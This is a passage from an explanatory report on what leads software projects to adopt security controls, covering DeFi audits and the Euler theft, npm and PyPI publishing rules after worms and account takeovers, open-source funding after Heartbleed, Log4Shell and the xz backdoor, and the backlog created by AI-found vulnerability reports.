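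The second correction uses an instrument, an outside event that pushes some teams towards an audit for reasons unrelated to their risk. The event here was the FBI's advice, after which audits became about 11 percentage points more common among protocols governed by token holders, relative to other protocols. If audits prevent hacks, the protocols governed by token holders should have suffered fewer hacks. Landsman and colleagues conclude that audits had no effect, but the margin of error was so wide that the test could not have detected even a large effect.

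Audits probably help, because auditors find serious flaws and teams fix them. But if a protocol has ten flaws and its team fixes eight, it can still lose everything through either of the remaining two.

The evidence for hiring top-tier auditors is mixed. One analysis that statistically corrected for selection found no benefit. Landsman and colleagues report a more favourable result using the release of ChatGPT as an instrument. After the release, teams that kept their code in a public repository could review it more cheaply themselves, and their use of top-tier auditors fell by 17 points. From this change, the study estimates that hiring such an auditor lowered the risk of a hack. The estimated effect on the size of losses is not statistically significant, although the study describes it as if it were. A further test based on differences between blockchains also favours top-tier firms.

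The ChatGPT test is valid only if ChatGPT's release affected hacks solely through teams' choice of auditor, which is doubtful. Developers also began writing code with ChatGPT, perhaps adding bugs, and thieves could use it to study code in public repositories. Either change could have caused more hacks at these protocols and made top-tier auditors look more useful than they were.

A simple comparison found that the risk of a hack was 0.4 percentage points lower when a protocol had a bug bounty. Landsman and colleagues then used the ChatGPT release again and estimated a reduction of 28 points. This cannot be true of a typical protocol, since only 4% suffered a hack in the six months after launch. The first ChatGPT test also implies that protocols with public repositories suffered more hacks after the release, while the second implies that they suffered fewer. The samples differ, but this conflict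 is a reason not to rely on either result. Lyandres (2024), summarizing the study in *Auditing decentralized finance (DeFi) protocols*, calls the evidence "descriptive" and does not mention a lower risk of hacks from top-tier audits.

An earlier estimate by Zhou and colleagues is much more encouraging. They found that attackers had hit 23 of 563 audited protocols (4.1%) and 33 of 213 unaudited ones (15.5%) by April 2022. They concluded that an audit can cut the risk of attack by a factor of four, but called this a rough approximation because it rests on only 56 attacked protocols.

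When the audit records were collected may explain much of the disagreement. Zhou and colleagues took theirs from June 2022, after the attacks. Protocols that survived had time to buy an audit after launch, but those that collapsed early did not, which makes audited protocols look safer. Landsman and colleagues avoided this problem by counting only audits completed before launch. Zhou and colleagues also did not correct for selection, and careful teams may both buy audits and write better code. The study by Landsman and colleagues is therefore the better guide to the average audit. The case for top-tier firms and bounties is plausible but unproven.

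### Euler's missing check

Euler had used six auditors before the $197 million theft of March 2023, according to Rekt's *Euler Finance*. The flaw was in a function that Euler's developers had added in an upgrade the year before, which let users donate collateral to the protocol's reserves. Unlike every other function that moved users' funds, it did not check that the account could still cover its debts, as the auditing firm Veridise explains.

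An attacker could profit by giving money away. In an example with invented figures, the attacker puts in $10 and uses Euler's borrowing system to build an account with $100 of collateral and $90 of debt.

1. The attacker donates $20 of the collateral. The account now has $80 of collateral and cannot cover its debt.
2. A second account, which the attacker also controls, liquidates the first. At a 20% discount, it takes the $80 of collateral in return for taking over $64 of debt, a gain of $16.
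3. The attacker abandons the first account, which still owes $26. The donated $20 covers most of this, and the protocol loses the other $6, which is the attacker's profit.

The attacker did this on a huge scale with flash loans, which a borrower takes out and repays within a single transaction.

CryptoPotato reported that Euler's auditor Omniscia said the donation function was outside the scope of its own reviews and that another audit had covered it. The flaw then remained on the blockchain for about eight months. Veridise argues that a reviewer can easily notice a missing check but has to understand the whole protocol to see how a thief could exploit it. Balancer's rounding error, which also survived several audits, likewise became dangerous only in combination with other features.

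Euler recovered the money by investigating and negotiating. It offered a $1 million reward, and the thief, who used the name Jacob, apologized in blockchain messages, according to Blockworks' *Euler Exploiter Says 'Sorry,' Returns Stolen $177M*. On 4 April, three weeks after the theft, Euler announced that the thief had returned all recoverable funds, The Daily Hodl (2023) reported. DL News later put the recovery at $240 million, more than Euler had lost, presumably because some returned assets had risen in price.

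After this near miss, Euler had its repayment contract audited before it repaid users. Zellic's *Euler* (2023) describes the two-day audit. Euler then spent more than a year on a new version. Bloch's *We're back* (May 2024) reported that Euler was about to relaunch with a design meant to be safer. Reviewers examined the new components separately. For example, ChainSecurity issued its *Code Assessment of the Ethereum Vault Connector Smart Contracts* (2024) six weeks before its report on the Vault Kit.

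Euler had bought many audits before the 2023 theft, so its later ones are weak evidence that a loss makes a team adopt audits. Its pre-execution check is a clearer change, because it can block a similar theft even if every auditor missed the bug. Euler's chief executive, Michael Bentley, told DL News after the relaunch that he was still nervous about security.

### What a client's loss costs the auditor

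Auditors are paid before anyone knows whether the code is safe, and their main penalty for missing a flaw is lost business. Landsman and colleagues found that within three months of a theft from a client, a top-tier auditor's market share fell by 4.2 percentage points, about a fifth of the average share of 20%. They found no statistically significant loss after six or twelve months and inferred that the damage is temporary, but the twelve-month estimate is so imprecise that it is consistent with either a full recovery or a loss as large as the first.

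If the share does recover after three months, the auditor loses roughly 5% of a year's new work because of the theft. The average theft in the same data cost the protocol and its users more than $20 million. An auditor therefore bears little of the harm from a missed flaw and has limited reason to spend another week looking for one.

An auditor can also win clients without finding more flaws. *The Role of Auditor Reputation in an Emerging Audit Marketplace* reports that auditors build their reputations partly through advertising. Three firms had audited Poly Network before thieves took about $610 million from it in August 2021. CertiK published a detailed explanation within 48 hours, and its market share fell from about 35% to 25% before recovering. PeckShield posted live updates on Twitter but never fully regained its share. Hacken said little in public, and its share dropped from 15–20%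 to below 5%.

Landsman and colleagues attribute much of the difference to how the firms communicated. Three firms are too few to establish that, especially since new competitors were entering the market. But if communication did matter that much, an auditor can protect its business by explaining a theft well, which costs less than reviewing every client's code more thoroughly.

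## Publishing rules at open-source package registries

A package registry can set a rule for everyone who publishes through it, whereas an audit protects one project and each team decides whether to buy one. npm and PyPI have both set such rules, much as LayerZero did when it changed what its verifier would sign. npm's history is especially useful because it includes warnings, near misses, losses and decisions about the same few controls over ten years.

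### From maintainer to user

A maintainer usually keeps a package's source code on GitHub, a site for storing and developing software. GitHub's owner bought npm in 2020. To release a new version, the maintainer uploads it to the registry. The command that installs a package also fetches every package it depends on, and by default npm accepts newer compatible versions of those dependencies. A malicious release can therefore reach developers who have never heard of the package. Until July 2026, npm also ran any installation scripts in these packages automatically, so an attacker's code could run before anyone used the package.

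Two-factor login protects the maintainer's account by requiring a second proof of identity besides the password. This may be a one-time code from an app, but a fake login page can capture the code and pass it on to the real site. A passkey or hardware key is safer because it works only on that site.

Nesbitt (2026) points out that many projects publish from an automated build service, which cannot tap a security key. Maintainers have traditionally stored a token in the service, which is a string of characters that works like a password but doesn't require a second factor. Anyone who copies the token can publish until it expires or someone revokes it, so a shorter lifetime limits the damage.

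Trusted publishing lets maintainers publish packages without a stored token. The maintainer tells the registry which build workflow, in which code repository, may publish the package. At each release, the build service gives that workflow a short-lived credential, which the registry checks against the maintainer's instructions. There is no lasting token to steal, but anyone who gains control of the repository may still be able to publish.

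A maintainer signs a package with a private key, and users can check with the matching public key that nobody has altered the package since. A provenance record is a signed statement of which repository and workflow built a package, but neither this record nor the maintainer's signature shows that the code is safe.

Staged publishing on npm holds a new version in a queue until a maintainer approves it with a second factor (InfoQ, *npm Staged Publishing Available*, 2026). The build service can still upload the version without anyone present, but users cannot install it until it is approved.

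### The worm that npm expected

In January 2016 the developer Sam Saccone sent npm a design for a worm, a malicious program that spreads by itself. An attacker would trick one maintainer into installing an infected package. The package's installation script would use the maintainer's saved login to publish new versions of all that person's packages, each of which would install the worm on other maintainers' computers. According to the timeline in CERT Coordination Center's *npm fails to restrict the actions of malicious npm packages* (2016), npm received a working demonstration and confirmed four days later that the system worked as intended and that it did not plan a fix.

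npm said in *Package install scripts vulnerability* that the benefit of install scripts, which packages used to compile code and set themselves up, outweighed the risk of worms. It could halt all publishing if a worm appeared, and cautious users could turn the scripts off. Bruant (2016) objected in *Defeating the npm worm* that npm had not really addressed the threat because it had left its default settings unchanged.

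The Shai-Hulud worm appeared on 14 September 2025. It used installation scripts to steal tokens and other secrets, then used them to publish infected versions of more packages. GitHub removed more than 500 compromised packages and blocked uploads that contained the malware, according to its *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025). This was close to the response npm had planned in 2016, but removing a package does not recover the secrets it has already stolen. In July 2026, version 12 of npm's program stopped running installation scripts unless the user allows them, as GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced.

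npm refused a control for a stated reason, suffered the predicted loss and adopted the control within ten months. The control's drawback remained, since some packages still need their scripts. The loss is the most likely reason for the change. GitHub might have judged the drawback differently from npm's earlier owners, but it had kept the old default for five years before the worm.

### Two-factor login, from optional to compulsory

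npm, however, offered two-factor login before a major loss. The *mozilla internship writeup* recounts that in 2017 a researcher known as ChALkeR guessed or found enough passwords to publish new versions of 14% of npm's packages. npm reset thousands of passwords. Half of all npm packages depended, directly or indirectly, on packages controlled by the affected accounts, according to *Npm Password Resets Show Developers Need Better Security Practices* (2017).

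On 4 October 2017, npm introduced optional two-factor login. *Node.js just got better enterprise security* (Harris, 2017) described npm as the first registry to offer this to publishers. npm stated in its announcement that leaked credentials had never caused a major security incident there. The near miss may have hastened the change but did not prompt it, because npm was already working on two-factor login in March 2016.

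Nine months later, an attacker took over the account of a maintainer of ESLint, a popular tool for checking JavaScript. According to ESLint's *Postmortem for Malicious Packages Published on July 12th, 2018* (2018), the maintainer had reused a password and had not turned on two-factor login. The malicious release tried to steal other users' tokens. npm's *Incident report* (2018) estimates that the attacker could have obtained tokens for about 4,500 accounts, although npm found no evidence that they were used. npm revoked every existing token and recommended two-factor login to all package authors. Projects could also require a one-time code for every release, according to npm's *Two-factor authentication protection for packages*, but both protections remained voluntary.

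In late 2021 attackers took over three more popular packages, ua-parser-js, coa and rc. That November GitHub promised to require two-factor login from maintainers of popular packages. The following year it said it had made the promise in response to "an unprecedented series of account takeovers" involving accounts without two-factor login. Few registry changes are so explicitly linked to a loss. The timing also fits a finding from disaster research that change is more likely to follow several events than a single one, since the ESLint takeover alone had not prompted the requirement.

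GitHub's November post also disclosed a flaw, found by two researchers, that let an attacker publish new versions of any npm package without permission. GitHub fixed it within six hours and found no misuse in its records, which went back to September 2020. Two-factor login would not have prevented such an attack, because the registry failed to check permissions properly.

The requirement took effect in stages during 2022, first for maintainers of the 100 packages with the most dependents, then for those of the top 500. GitHub planned to finish with maintainers of packages that had more than a million weekly downloads or 500 dependents.

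### What npm changed after the worm

Shortly before Shai-Hulud, an attacker phished the maintainer of the debug and chalk packages, who was already using one-time codes. The two attacks showed the limits of the 2022 rule, which accepted codes that a fake website could capture and still allowed long-lived tokens.

GitHub had added trusted publishing to npm two months earlier and had intended to let its use grow naturally. In September 2025 it dropped that approach because, it said, attackers were "not waiting". It planned to allow only three ways to publish: by hand with two-factor login, with a token that lasted seven days, or through trusted publishing. GitHub changed its position after the loss and gave the loss as its reason, which is strong evidence that the loss caused the change.

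The rules that followed were milder than the plan. GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025) announced that npm would stop allowing new setups for one-time codes, but existing ones continued to work. On 9 December 2025 GitHub revoked npm's oldest type of token. Its replacement could last 90 days and could still skip two-factor login, according to GitHub's *npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available* (2025). Since the end of July 2026, tokens that skip two-factor login have been unable to add maintainers or create more tokens. GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026) sets a target of January 2027, 16 months after the plan, for ending their ability to publish directly.

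| Date | Event at npm | Whether the control existed, and who had warned |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2016 | npm declines to turn off installation scripts | Users could turn them off themselves. Saccone had warned of a worm. |
| October 2017 | npm offers two-factor login | ChALkeR had exposed weak passwords. |
| July 2018 | An attacker takes over an ESLint maintainer's account | Two-factor login had been available for nine months. |
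| Late 2021 | After three takeovers, GitHub promises compulsory two-factor login for popular packages | It had been available for four years, and npm had recommended it since 2018. |
| September 2025 | An attacker phishes a maintainer, then Shai-Hulud spreads | Hardware keys and trusted publishing were available. Saccone's warning was nine years old. |
| December 2025 | GitHub revokes the oldest tokens | Tokens with narrower powers already existed. |
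| May 2026 | npm releases staged publishing | Users had requested it for years. |
| July 2026 | npm turns off installation scripts by default | The setting was at least ten years old. |
| August 2026 | The ChainDrop worm infects more than 430 packages | Staged publishing was available but optional. |

GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security*, written after a second wave of Shai-Hulud attacks, acknowledged requests for staged publishing. By 2026, attacks on packages were so frequent that, as with DeFi exploits, timing alone is weak evidence that an attack led to a rule change. GitHub's stated reasons and the match between each attack and the weakness it exposed are better evidence.

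Trusted publishing, one of GitHub's earlier remedies, links a package to a repository by name, and an attacker might claim a name that its owner has abandoned. To correct this weakness, GitHub began cancelling links that nobody had validated within 48 hours in October 2026, after a flaw had left more than 1,500 packages open to hijacking, according to *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (The Hacker News, 2026).

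### PyPI and the other registries

PyPI has gone further than npm by requiring two-factor login from every account since 1 January 2024. It had offered two-factor login as an option since 2019. In May 2022 an attacker took over the ctx package by registering the expired web domain behind its maintainer's email address and resetting the password. That July PyPI announced that maintainers of its most critical projects would have to use two-factor login, and it offered them 4,000 free hardware keys. In August a phishing campaign compromised several maintainers' accounts. PyPI announced the requirement for all accounts in May 2023.

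These incidents were smaller than those at npm, and the phishing came after PyPI had begun to require two-factor login. The phishing may have persuaded PyPI to extend the rule, but the order of events does not show this, and the 2021 takeovers at npm could have had as much influence.

Nesbitt compared login rules at 25 registries in August 2026.

| Two-factor login | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
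| Required for every account | 2 | PyPI, NuGet |
| Required for some maintainers or some ways of publishing | 2 | npm, RubyGems |
| Operator plans to require it | 1 | Packagist |
| Depends on GitHub's rules for contributors | 6 | Homebrew, conda-forge |
| Not required | 11 | Docker Hub, Maven Central, crates.io |
| Does not apply, mostly because publishers have no accounts | 3 | Go |

NuGet, which serves Microsoft's .NET software, started requiring two-factor authentication in March 2022, before PyPI did. Nesbitt thinks a registry's position depends mostly on whose accounts it uses. NuGet could send users to Microsoft's existing two-factor system, while PyPI had to build and support its own. npm's losses may also have influenced NuGet's rule, because it came four months after GitHub's promise and Microsoft owns both GitHub and NuGet.

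Losses do not always lead to stricter rules. Docker Hub, which distributes container images (packages that contain a program and everything it needs to run), still did not require two-factor login in August 2026. More than 100,000 of its users had to secure their accounts after a breach in April 2019. *Batten Down Your Packages* (Vanderlee and Carrera, 2026) also lists Docker Hub among the targets of a criminal group called TeamPCP in early 2026.

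PyPI responded more quickly to the 2026 attacks. TeamPCP and others had added malicious files to existing releases, which users may trust because they have already tested them. Since July, PyPI has rejected new files for any release more than 14 days old. Vanderlee and Carrera connect the rule to attacks on the packages LiteLLM and Telnyx. The rule is a narrow correction, like the ones that DeFi projects made after their losses.

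### What persuades maintainers to sign

A registry operator can offer a control for years without many maintainers using it. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) examines whether attacks, registry rules or better tools lead more maintainers to sign their work. It covers PyPI, Docker Hub, Hugging Face (the main site for sharing AI models) and Maven Central, which distributes Java packages and has required signatures since 2005. The data run from January 2015 to December 2023 and include only packages with at least five versions. For Maven Central, the study used a sample of about 50,000 packages.

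| Registry | Signed in 2023 | Valid among those signed | Valid among all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central | 97.1% | 72.9% | 70.8% |
| Docker Hub | 1.0% | 100% | 1.0% |
| PyPI | 0.2% | 48.4% | 0.1% |
| Hugging Face | 0.1% | 23.9% | 0.01% |

The last column multiplies the other two, using exact counts for Hugging Face. Hugging Face users sign individual changes to a model's files, called "commits". In 2023 they signed about 1,240 of 2.02 million commits, and only 296 of those signatures were valid. Hugging Face had no policy on signing and did not publish the keys, so Schorlemmer and colleagues had to rely on the site's own label for whether a signature was valid.

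Maven's rule produced many signatures but also many bad ones. Most failures involved public keys that had expired or could not be found. The researchers counted a signature as invalid if its key had since expired, even if the key was good when the maintainer signed, so the table understates how many maintainers signed correctly. Docker Hub had no failures because its signing tool prevented users from creating invalid signatures.

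To look for causes, the researchers used a quasi-experiment, which compares groups that experienced different events but were not randomly assigned to them. A policy change at one registry should affect signing only there, while a famous attack should affect several registries. They compared daily signing rates in the six months before and after selected events.

Policy changes had the expected effects on signing. In March 2018, PyPI removed parts of its website that encouraged signing, and signing fell. In September 2019, Docker Hub made information about its images more visible, and signing rose early the next year. Schorlemmer and colleagues found no effect on signing from the 2019 breach at Docker Hub or from the 2020 attack on SolarWinds, a software company whose updates carried malware to its customers.

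The finding of "no effect" is not clear-cut. The tests for Maven and Docker Hub after SolarWinds, and for Docker Hub after its own breach, each gave a p-value of 0.021. This would pass the usual 5% threshold, but the study used 1% to reduce false alarms. The effect sizes, which put changes on a common scale, ranged from 0.122 to 0.144. Docker Hub showed an effect of 0.149 after PyPI changed its policy, though that change had no obvious reason to affect Docker Hub. Changes of this size therefore seem to occur even without a relevant event, and the researchers were probably right to dismiss them.

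It is more doubtful that these incidents gave maintainers a good reason to sign. The malicious SolarWinds update carried the company's own valid signature, and Log4j, another event on the researchers' list, was an accidental flaw in genuine code. Signing would have prevented neither, so maintainers who did nothing had not necessarily failed to learn from them. The study also had few registries where it could detect a response, because almost everyone at Maven already signed, PyPI was discouraging signatures, and Hugging Face had too few signatures to test.

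Maintainers who sign once tend to continue. On Docker Hub, 2.5% of all image versions were signed, compared with 88% of those that followed a signed version of the same image. Schorlemmer and colleagues attribute this to the effort of getting started. Some of the difference must also come from which maintainers choose to sign, since they would be more likely to sign later versions even if starting were easy.

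### How operators and maintainers differ

These histories partly support the idea that losses prompt registry operators to act, while maintainers respond mainly to rules and tools. GitHub changed its approach after losses in 2021 and 2025. But npm offered two-factor login before a major loss, Maven's signing rule is older than any attack in the study, and PyPI pioneered trusted publishing in April 2023, more than two years before Shai-Hulud. Losses seem to matter most when an operator makes a control compulsory or changes a default, because those steps burden people who did not ask for the control.

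There is stronger evidence that maintainers respond to rules. Besides Maven's signing rate, Nesbitt cites GitHub's report that 95% of the contributors it selected through 2023 for compulsory two-factor login had enrolled. It is harder to judge whether maintainers respond to losses, because Schorlemmer and colleagues measured whole registries and would not have noticed a change among the few people whose own packages an attacker had compromised. In DeFi, Landsman and colleagues found that teams reacted much more strongly to a theft from their own protocol than to one elsewhere. Maintainers could likewise react more strongly to an attack on their own packages.

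The signing data also predate the latest tools. With trusted publishing, maintainers do not have to manage a token, and the build service can create a provenance record automatically. Because signing takes less effort, more maintainers might have started doing it since 2023 without any rule or attack to prompt them.

### Which attacks the rules could have stopped

*A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises* (Valsorda, 2025) collects 18 cases in which attackers compromised or tried to compromise software that other projects depend on, and classifies them by how the attacker first gained access.

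| First way in | Cases | Rule that might have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 5 | Passkeys or hardware keys |
| Automated workflows that process strangers' contributions | 5 | Staged publishing, in some cases |
| Stolen or exposed long-lived credentials | 5, three of them presumed | Short-lived tokens or trusted publishing |
| Control given or sold to the attacker | 2 | None |
| Reclaimed domain names and usernames | 1 | Checks on abandoned names |

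Compulsory two-factor login alone would not have stopped the phishing. The maintainer of debug and chalk was using one-time codes, and the attack on the Python package num2words succeeded after PyPI had made two-factor login compulsory. Valsorda therefore recommends passkeys or hardware keys for every account that could give access to a maintainer's code, including email.

The automated workflows belong to GitHub, not the registries. Some run with access to a project's secrets whenever a stranger proposes a change. In all five cases, a stolen long-lived credential then helped the attackers go further. Short-lived tokens would have limited some of that damage, but several of the stolen tokens gave access to GitHub accounts, which a registry's rules do not cover. Login and token rules at registries could have blocked the attacker's initial access in at most about half of the 18 cases.

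Attackers have since used trusted publishing to release malicious packages. The ChainDrop worm began on 4 August 2026, when attackers compromised the GitHub account of a maintainer of keyv, a data storage package. Muncaster (2026) reports in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* that they added malicious files to its repository and immediately published a release with valid provenance. The provenance was accurate because the project's real workflow had built the malicious code. The worm then published 2,212 malicious releases of 444 packages, according to *Новый червь ChainDrop поразил более 400 NPM-пакетов* (2026).

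Two smaller attacks followed the same pattern. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reported ten malicious versions with valid provenance in late August. A month later, *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) described the same problem in another package. Trusted publishing still prevents the theft of registry tokens, but it makes access to the GitHub repository more valuable to attackers.

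Staged publishing might have stopped ChainDrop at keyv, because the attackers would have needed the maintainer's second factor for npm as well as control of the GitHub account. Users of npm 12, released four weeks earlier, also had some protection, because the worm started from an installation script. The worm could still have run if they used an infected package in their own programs.

Waiting before installing a new release protects users however an attacker gains access. In March 2026, attackers tricked the maintainer of axios, a package with over 100 million weekly downloads, and published malicious versions, which npm removed within three hours. Vanderlee and Carrera recommend that organizations wait at least 24 hours, which would have been long enough to avoid those versions. Since July, GitHub's automatic update service has waited three days by default. Waiting works as long as security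 companies examine new releases during the delay, but it also postpones urgent fixes.

### Extra work for unpaid maintainers

Maintainers can reasonably object that these rules make them work for other people's benefit. Many write packages in their spare time, while the companies that depend on the code contribute little to securing it. In July 2022, PyPI designated Markus Unterwaditzer's package atomicwrites as critical. He deleted it and uploaded it again to avoid the two-factor requirement, and the deletion broke other people's software. He later abandoned the package and said maintaining such popular software for free was not worth his time.

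Two-factor login takes little effort, especially with a free hardware key, and a stolen account can harm thousands of people. Maintainers have a stronger objection when rules change repeatedly. When GitHub revoked npm's oldest tokens, automated releases using them stopped until someone replaced the tokens. A token with a 90-day limit needs renewal about four times a year, and GitHub's original seven-day limit would have meant 52 renewals. Even maintainers who had moved to trusted publishing needed a separate long-lived token to change the label that marks a package's latest version. GitHub's *Opt-in dist-tag permissions for npm trusted publishing* (2026) announced a remedy on 30 September.

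GitHub has tried to make the next change easier for projects that cannot yet use trusted publishing. Its *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026) describes tokens that can upload a version but not release it. Someone must still approve each release, and a tired volunteer may approve one without reviewing it.

Valsorda limits his recommendations to professional maintainers who have the resources to follow them. He advises them not to hand a project over to an attacker, but a volunteer who no longer has time for a package may welcome any offer of help. Publishing rules could make such handovers more likely if they add to the pressure on volunteers' time. Login checks would not stop an attacker who had been given access by the maintainer, as happened when the maintainer of the compression project xz accepted an attacker's help.

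## Money and maintainers for critical open-source code

Most Linux systems included xz, but Lasse Collin maintained it unpaid in his spare time, and he accepted help from someone who turned out to be an attacker. Paying people to maintain such code is itself a safety control, because somebody has to review changes and repair flaws. But no registry can require it, and somebody has to raise the money every year.

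### Why widely used code has few paid maintainers

A company that uses an open-source library gets the same code whether or not it helps to pay for it. This is Olson's free-rider problem on a very large scale. In their 2024 paper *The Value of Open Source Software*, Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou estimated that rewriting the most widely used open-source code from scratch would cost about $4 billion, and that the total would be $8.8 trillion if every company that uses the code had to write its own version. About 5% of the developers created more than 95% of that value.

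Companies pay for some of this work, and their employees write most of the Linux kernel. But a company usually wants a particular feature or support for its own hardware, and it can leave routine review to others.

Open-source licences also disclaim liability. The popular MIT licence, for example, supplies code "as is" and frees the code's authors from liability for any damage. Volunteers could hardly publish code on other terms, but because users cannot recover their losses from maintainers, maintainers have no legal reason to spend money on security. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, puts some of the responsibility on companies that sell products containing open-source code, though most of its duties begin only in December 2027.

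### Heartbleed

OpenSSL is a library that encrypts connections to websites. In early 2014 it had one full-time developer, Stephen Henson. Steve Marquess, who managed the project's finances, wrote in *Of Money, Responsibility, and Pride* (April 2014) that OpenSSL usually received about $2,000 a year in donations. Contract work brought in more, but clients mostly paid for features they wanted. Critics had complained about the code's quality for years, though nobody is known to have warned publicly about the Heartbleed bug before its disclosure.

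The bug was in a "heartbeat" function, which lets one computer check that another is still connected. The first computer sends a short message and states its length, and the second sends the message back. OpenSSL did not check the stated length. An attacker could send one byte, claim it was 64,000 bytes and receive whatever else was nearby in the server's memory, including any passwords or encryption keys. The flaw had been in released versions for two years when researchers disclosed it on 7 April 2014. About 17% of encrypted web servers were vulnerable.

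Donors gave OpenSSL roughly $9,000 in the following week. On 24 April the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that companies fund to support shared software, announced the Core Infrastructure Initiative. Thirteen companies each promised $100,000 a year for three years, or $3.9 million in total. The initiative paid two OpenSSL developers to work full time and hired the security firm NCC Group to audit the code, focusing on how it handled encrypted connections and memory.

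James Walden's 2020 study, *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project*, examined how OpenSSL changed after Heartbleed. By the end of 2016, developers were making three times as many changes a month and had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities. Walden argues that few flaws were on record before Heartbleed mostly because so little effort had gone into looking for them. The study covers only OpenSSL, and it cannot separate the effect of the money from that of the worldwide attention that came with it.

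Some of the support went to projects that had not failed. The initiative funded work on the Network Time Protocol, which keeps computers' clocks synchronized, and in 2015 it announced almost $500,000 for three projects that improve testing and verification across many programs. It also gave $60,000 to GnuPG, an encryption program that Werner Koch maintained almost alone. After the news organization ProPublica described Koch's finances in February 2015, Facebook and Stripe each promised another $50,000 a year. The European Parliament set aside €1 million for a pilot project that audited the password manager KeePass and the Apache web server.

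### Log4Shell

Log4j, a library that Java programs use to record events, received no such attention. Volunteers maintained it under the Apache Software Foundation. One of them, Ralph Goers, had a full-time job elsewhere and three sponsors on GitHub.

Since 2013, Log4j had let recorded messages contain instructions to look up information on another server. An attacker could type such an instruction into a login form. If the program recorded the attempt, it would contact the attacker's server and run the code it found there. Two researchers had shown at a 2016 security conference how attackers could abuse such lookups, although they did not single out Log4j.

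The flaw, in a library that nobody was paid full time to maintain, became public in December 2021, and attackers began using it widely almost at once. The US Cyber Safety Review Board reported in 2022 that one government department had spent 33,000 hours on its response, or about 16 years of full-time work for one person.

In May 2022 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which had absorbed the Core Infrastructure Initiative, published a ten-part mobilization plan. It sought about $150 million over two years, including money for annual outside reviews of up to 200 critical projects. Companies pledged a little over $30 million, about a fifth of the target. That pledge is hard to match to later spending because the money reached projects through several programmes and companies' own teams.

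Alpha-Omega, which Microsoft and Google started in February 2022 with $5 million, has the clearest record. It pays for security work at large projects and for automated scans of many smaller ones. Its first grants included $300,000 for Node.js and $400,000 each for the Python and Eclipse foundations. None of the three had just experienced a security crisis comparable to Log4Shell.

Germany started its Sovereign Tech Fund, now the Sovereign Tech Agency, in October 2022. By the end of 2024 it had committed more than €20 million to about 60 projects. Log4j received roughly €600,000, but most of the projects, unlike Log4j, had not had a well-known failure.

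Log4Shell probably made this money easier to raise, but wasn't the only reason for it. OpenSSF had announced $10 million in new commitments two months before the flaw became public, and a feasibility study for the German fund also predated the disclosure. Funding maintainers also doesn't ensure that everyone uses the fixed code. In 2024, 13% of Log4j downloads were still of vulnerable versions, according to the software company Sonatype.

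### The xz backdoor

In June 2022, Collin, the maintainer of xz, told people who were complaining about slow progress that he had long-term mental health problems and that xz was an unpaid hobby project. Some of the complaints were probably part of the attack. They put pressure on Collin to share control, and a helpful contributor using the name Jia Tan was ready to take it.

In February 2024, after two years of mostly useful work, Jia Tan released a version of xz containing a back door. On some Linux systems, the program that handles remote logins loads xz's code, so the holder of a secret key could have run commands on those machines. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins were taking half a second longer and traced the delay to xz. He published his findings on 29 March, before the release had spread much beyond test versions of Linux.

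No fund as large as the 2014 or 2022 pledges followed. OpenSSF warned other projects about similar approaches, and that November GitHub announced a $1.25 million fund offering $10,000 and security training to each of 125 projects. A grant of that size might pay for an audit but not a maintainer's salary. Even a salary might not have protected xz, since a paid maintainer could also have trusted someone who had contributed good code for two years. But it would have made Collin less dependent on a stranger's help.

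### Comparing funded and unfunded projects

There is little evidence on how much code safety improves with funding. *How to Not Get Rich*, a 2020 study by Cassandra Overney and colleagues, found 25,885 GitHub projects that asked for donations but no clear evidence that donations changed how active a project was. Most donations are small, so the study is weak evidence about the effect of salaries.

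Tidelift, a company that pays maintainers on behalf of business customers, reported in 2024 that paid maintainers were 55% more likely than unpaid ones to follow important security practices. Tidelift has an interest in that conclusion. The difference may also arise because well-run projects find it easier to attract money, a problem that also affects simple comparisons of audited and unaudited DeFi protocols. A funder with more good applicants than grants could choose among them by lottery and compare the funded projects with the unfunded ones, which would provide much better evidence.

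### More flaws than maintainers can fix

AI has made finding software flaws much easier than fixing them. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gives selected organizations access to its Mythos model to search important software for them. Anthropic also reports flaws to open-source projects itself and publishes a running count.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
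| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Reported flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported flaws not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the May figures, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November figures. The share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled from 6% to 12%, but maintainers fixed only about one flaw for every six or seven new reports, so the backlog tripled. It would be even larger if Anthropic could check its findings faster, because outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966 candidate flaws its models had produced by November.

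VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 fixes, fewer than Anthropic's 629. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the totals differ because VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, counted entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, whereas Anthropic counted every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch. Anthropic's figure is the better measure of repairs, but by either count, thousands of reports remain open.

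Many reports also turn out to be wrong or unimportant. The outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but that figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. More than 3,200 reports went to maintainers without such a review. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer project curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the first 34, he found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). People have examined curl unusually closely, so other projects may get more from such reports. Since 26 October, curl has required reports of low- and medium-severity flaws to be public, according to KIberblick.

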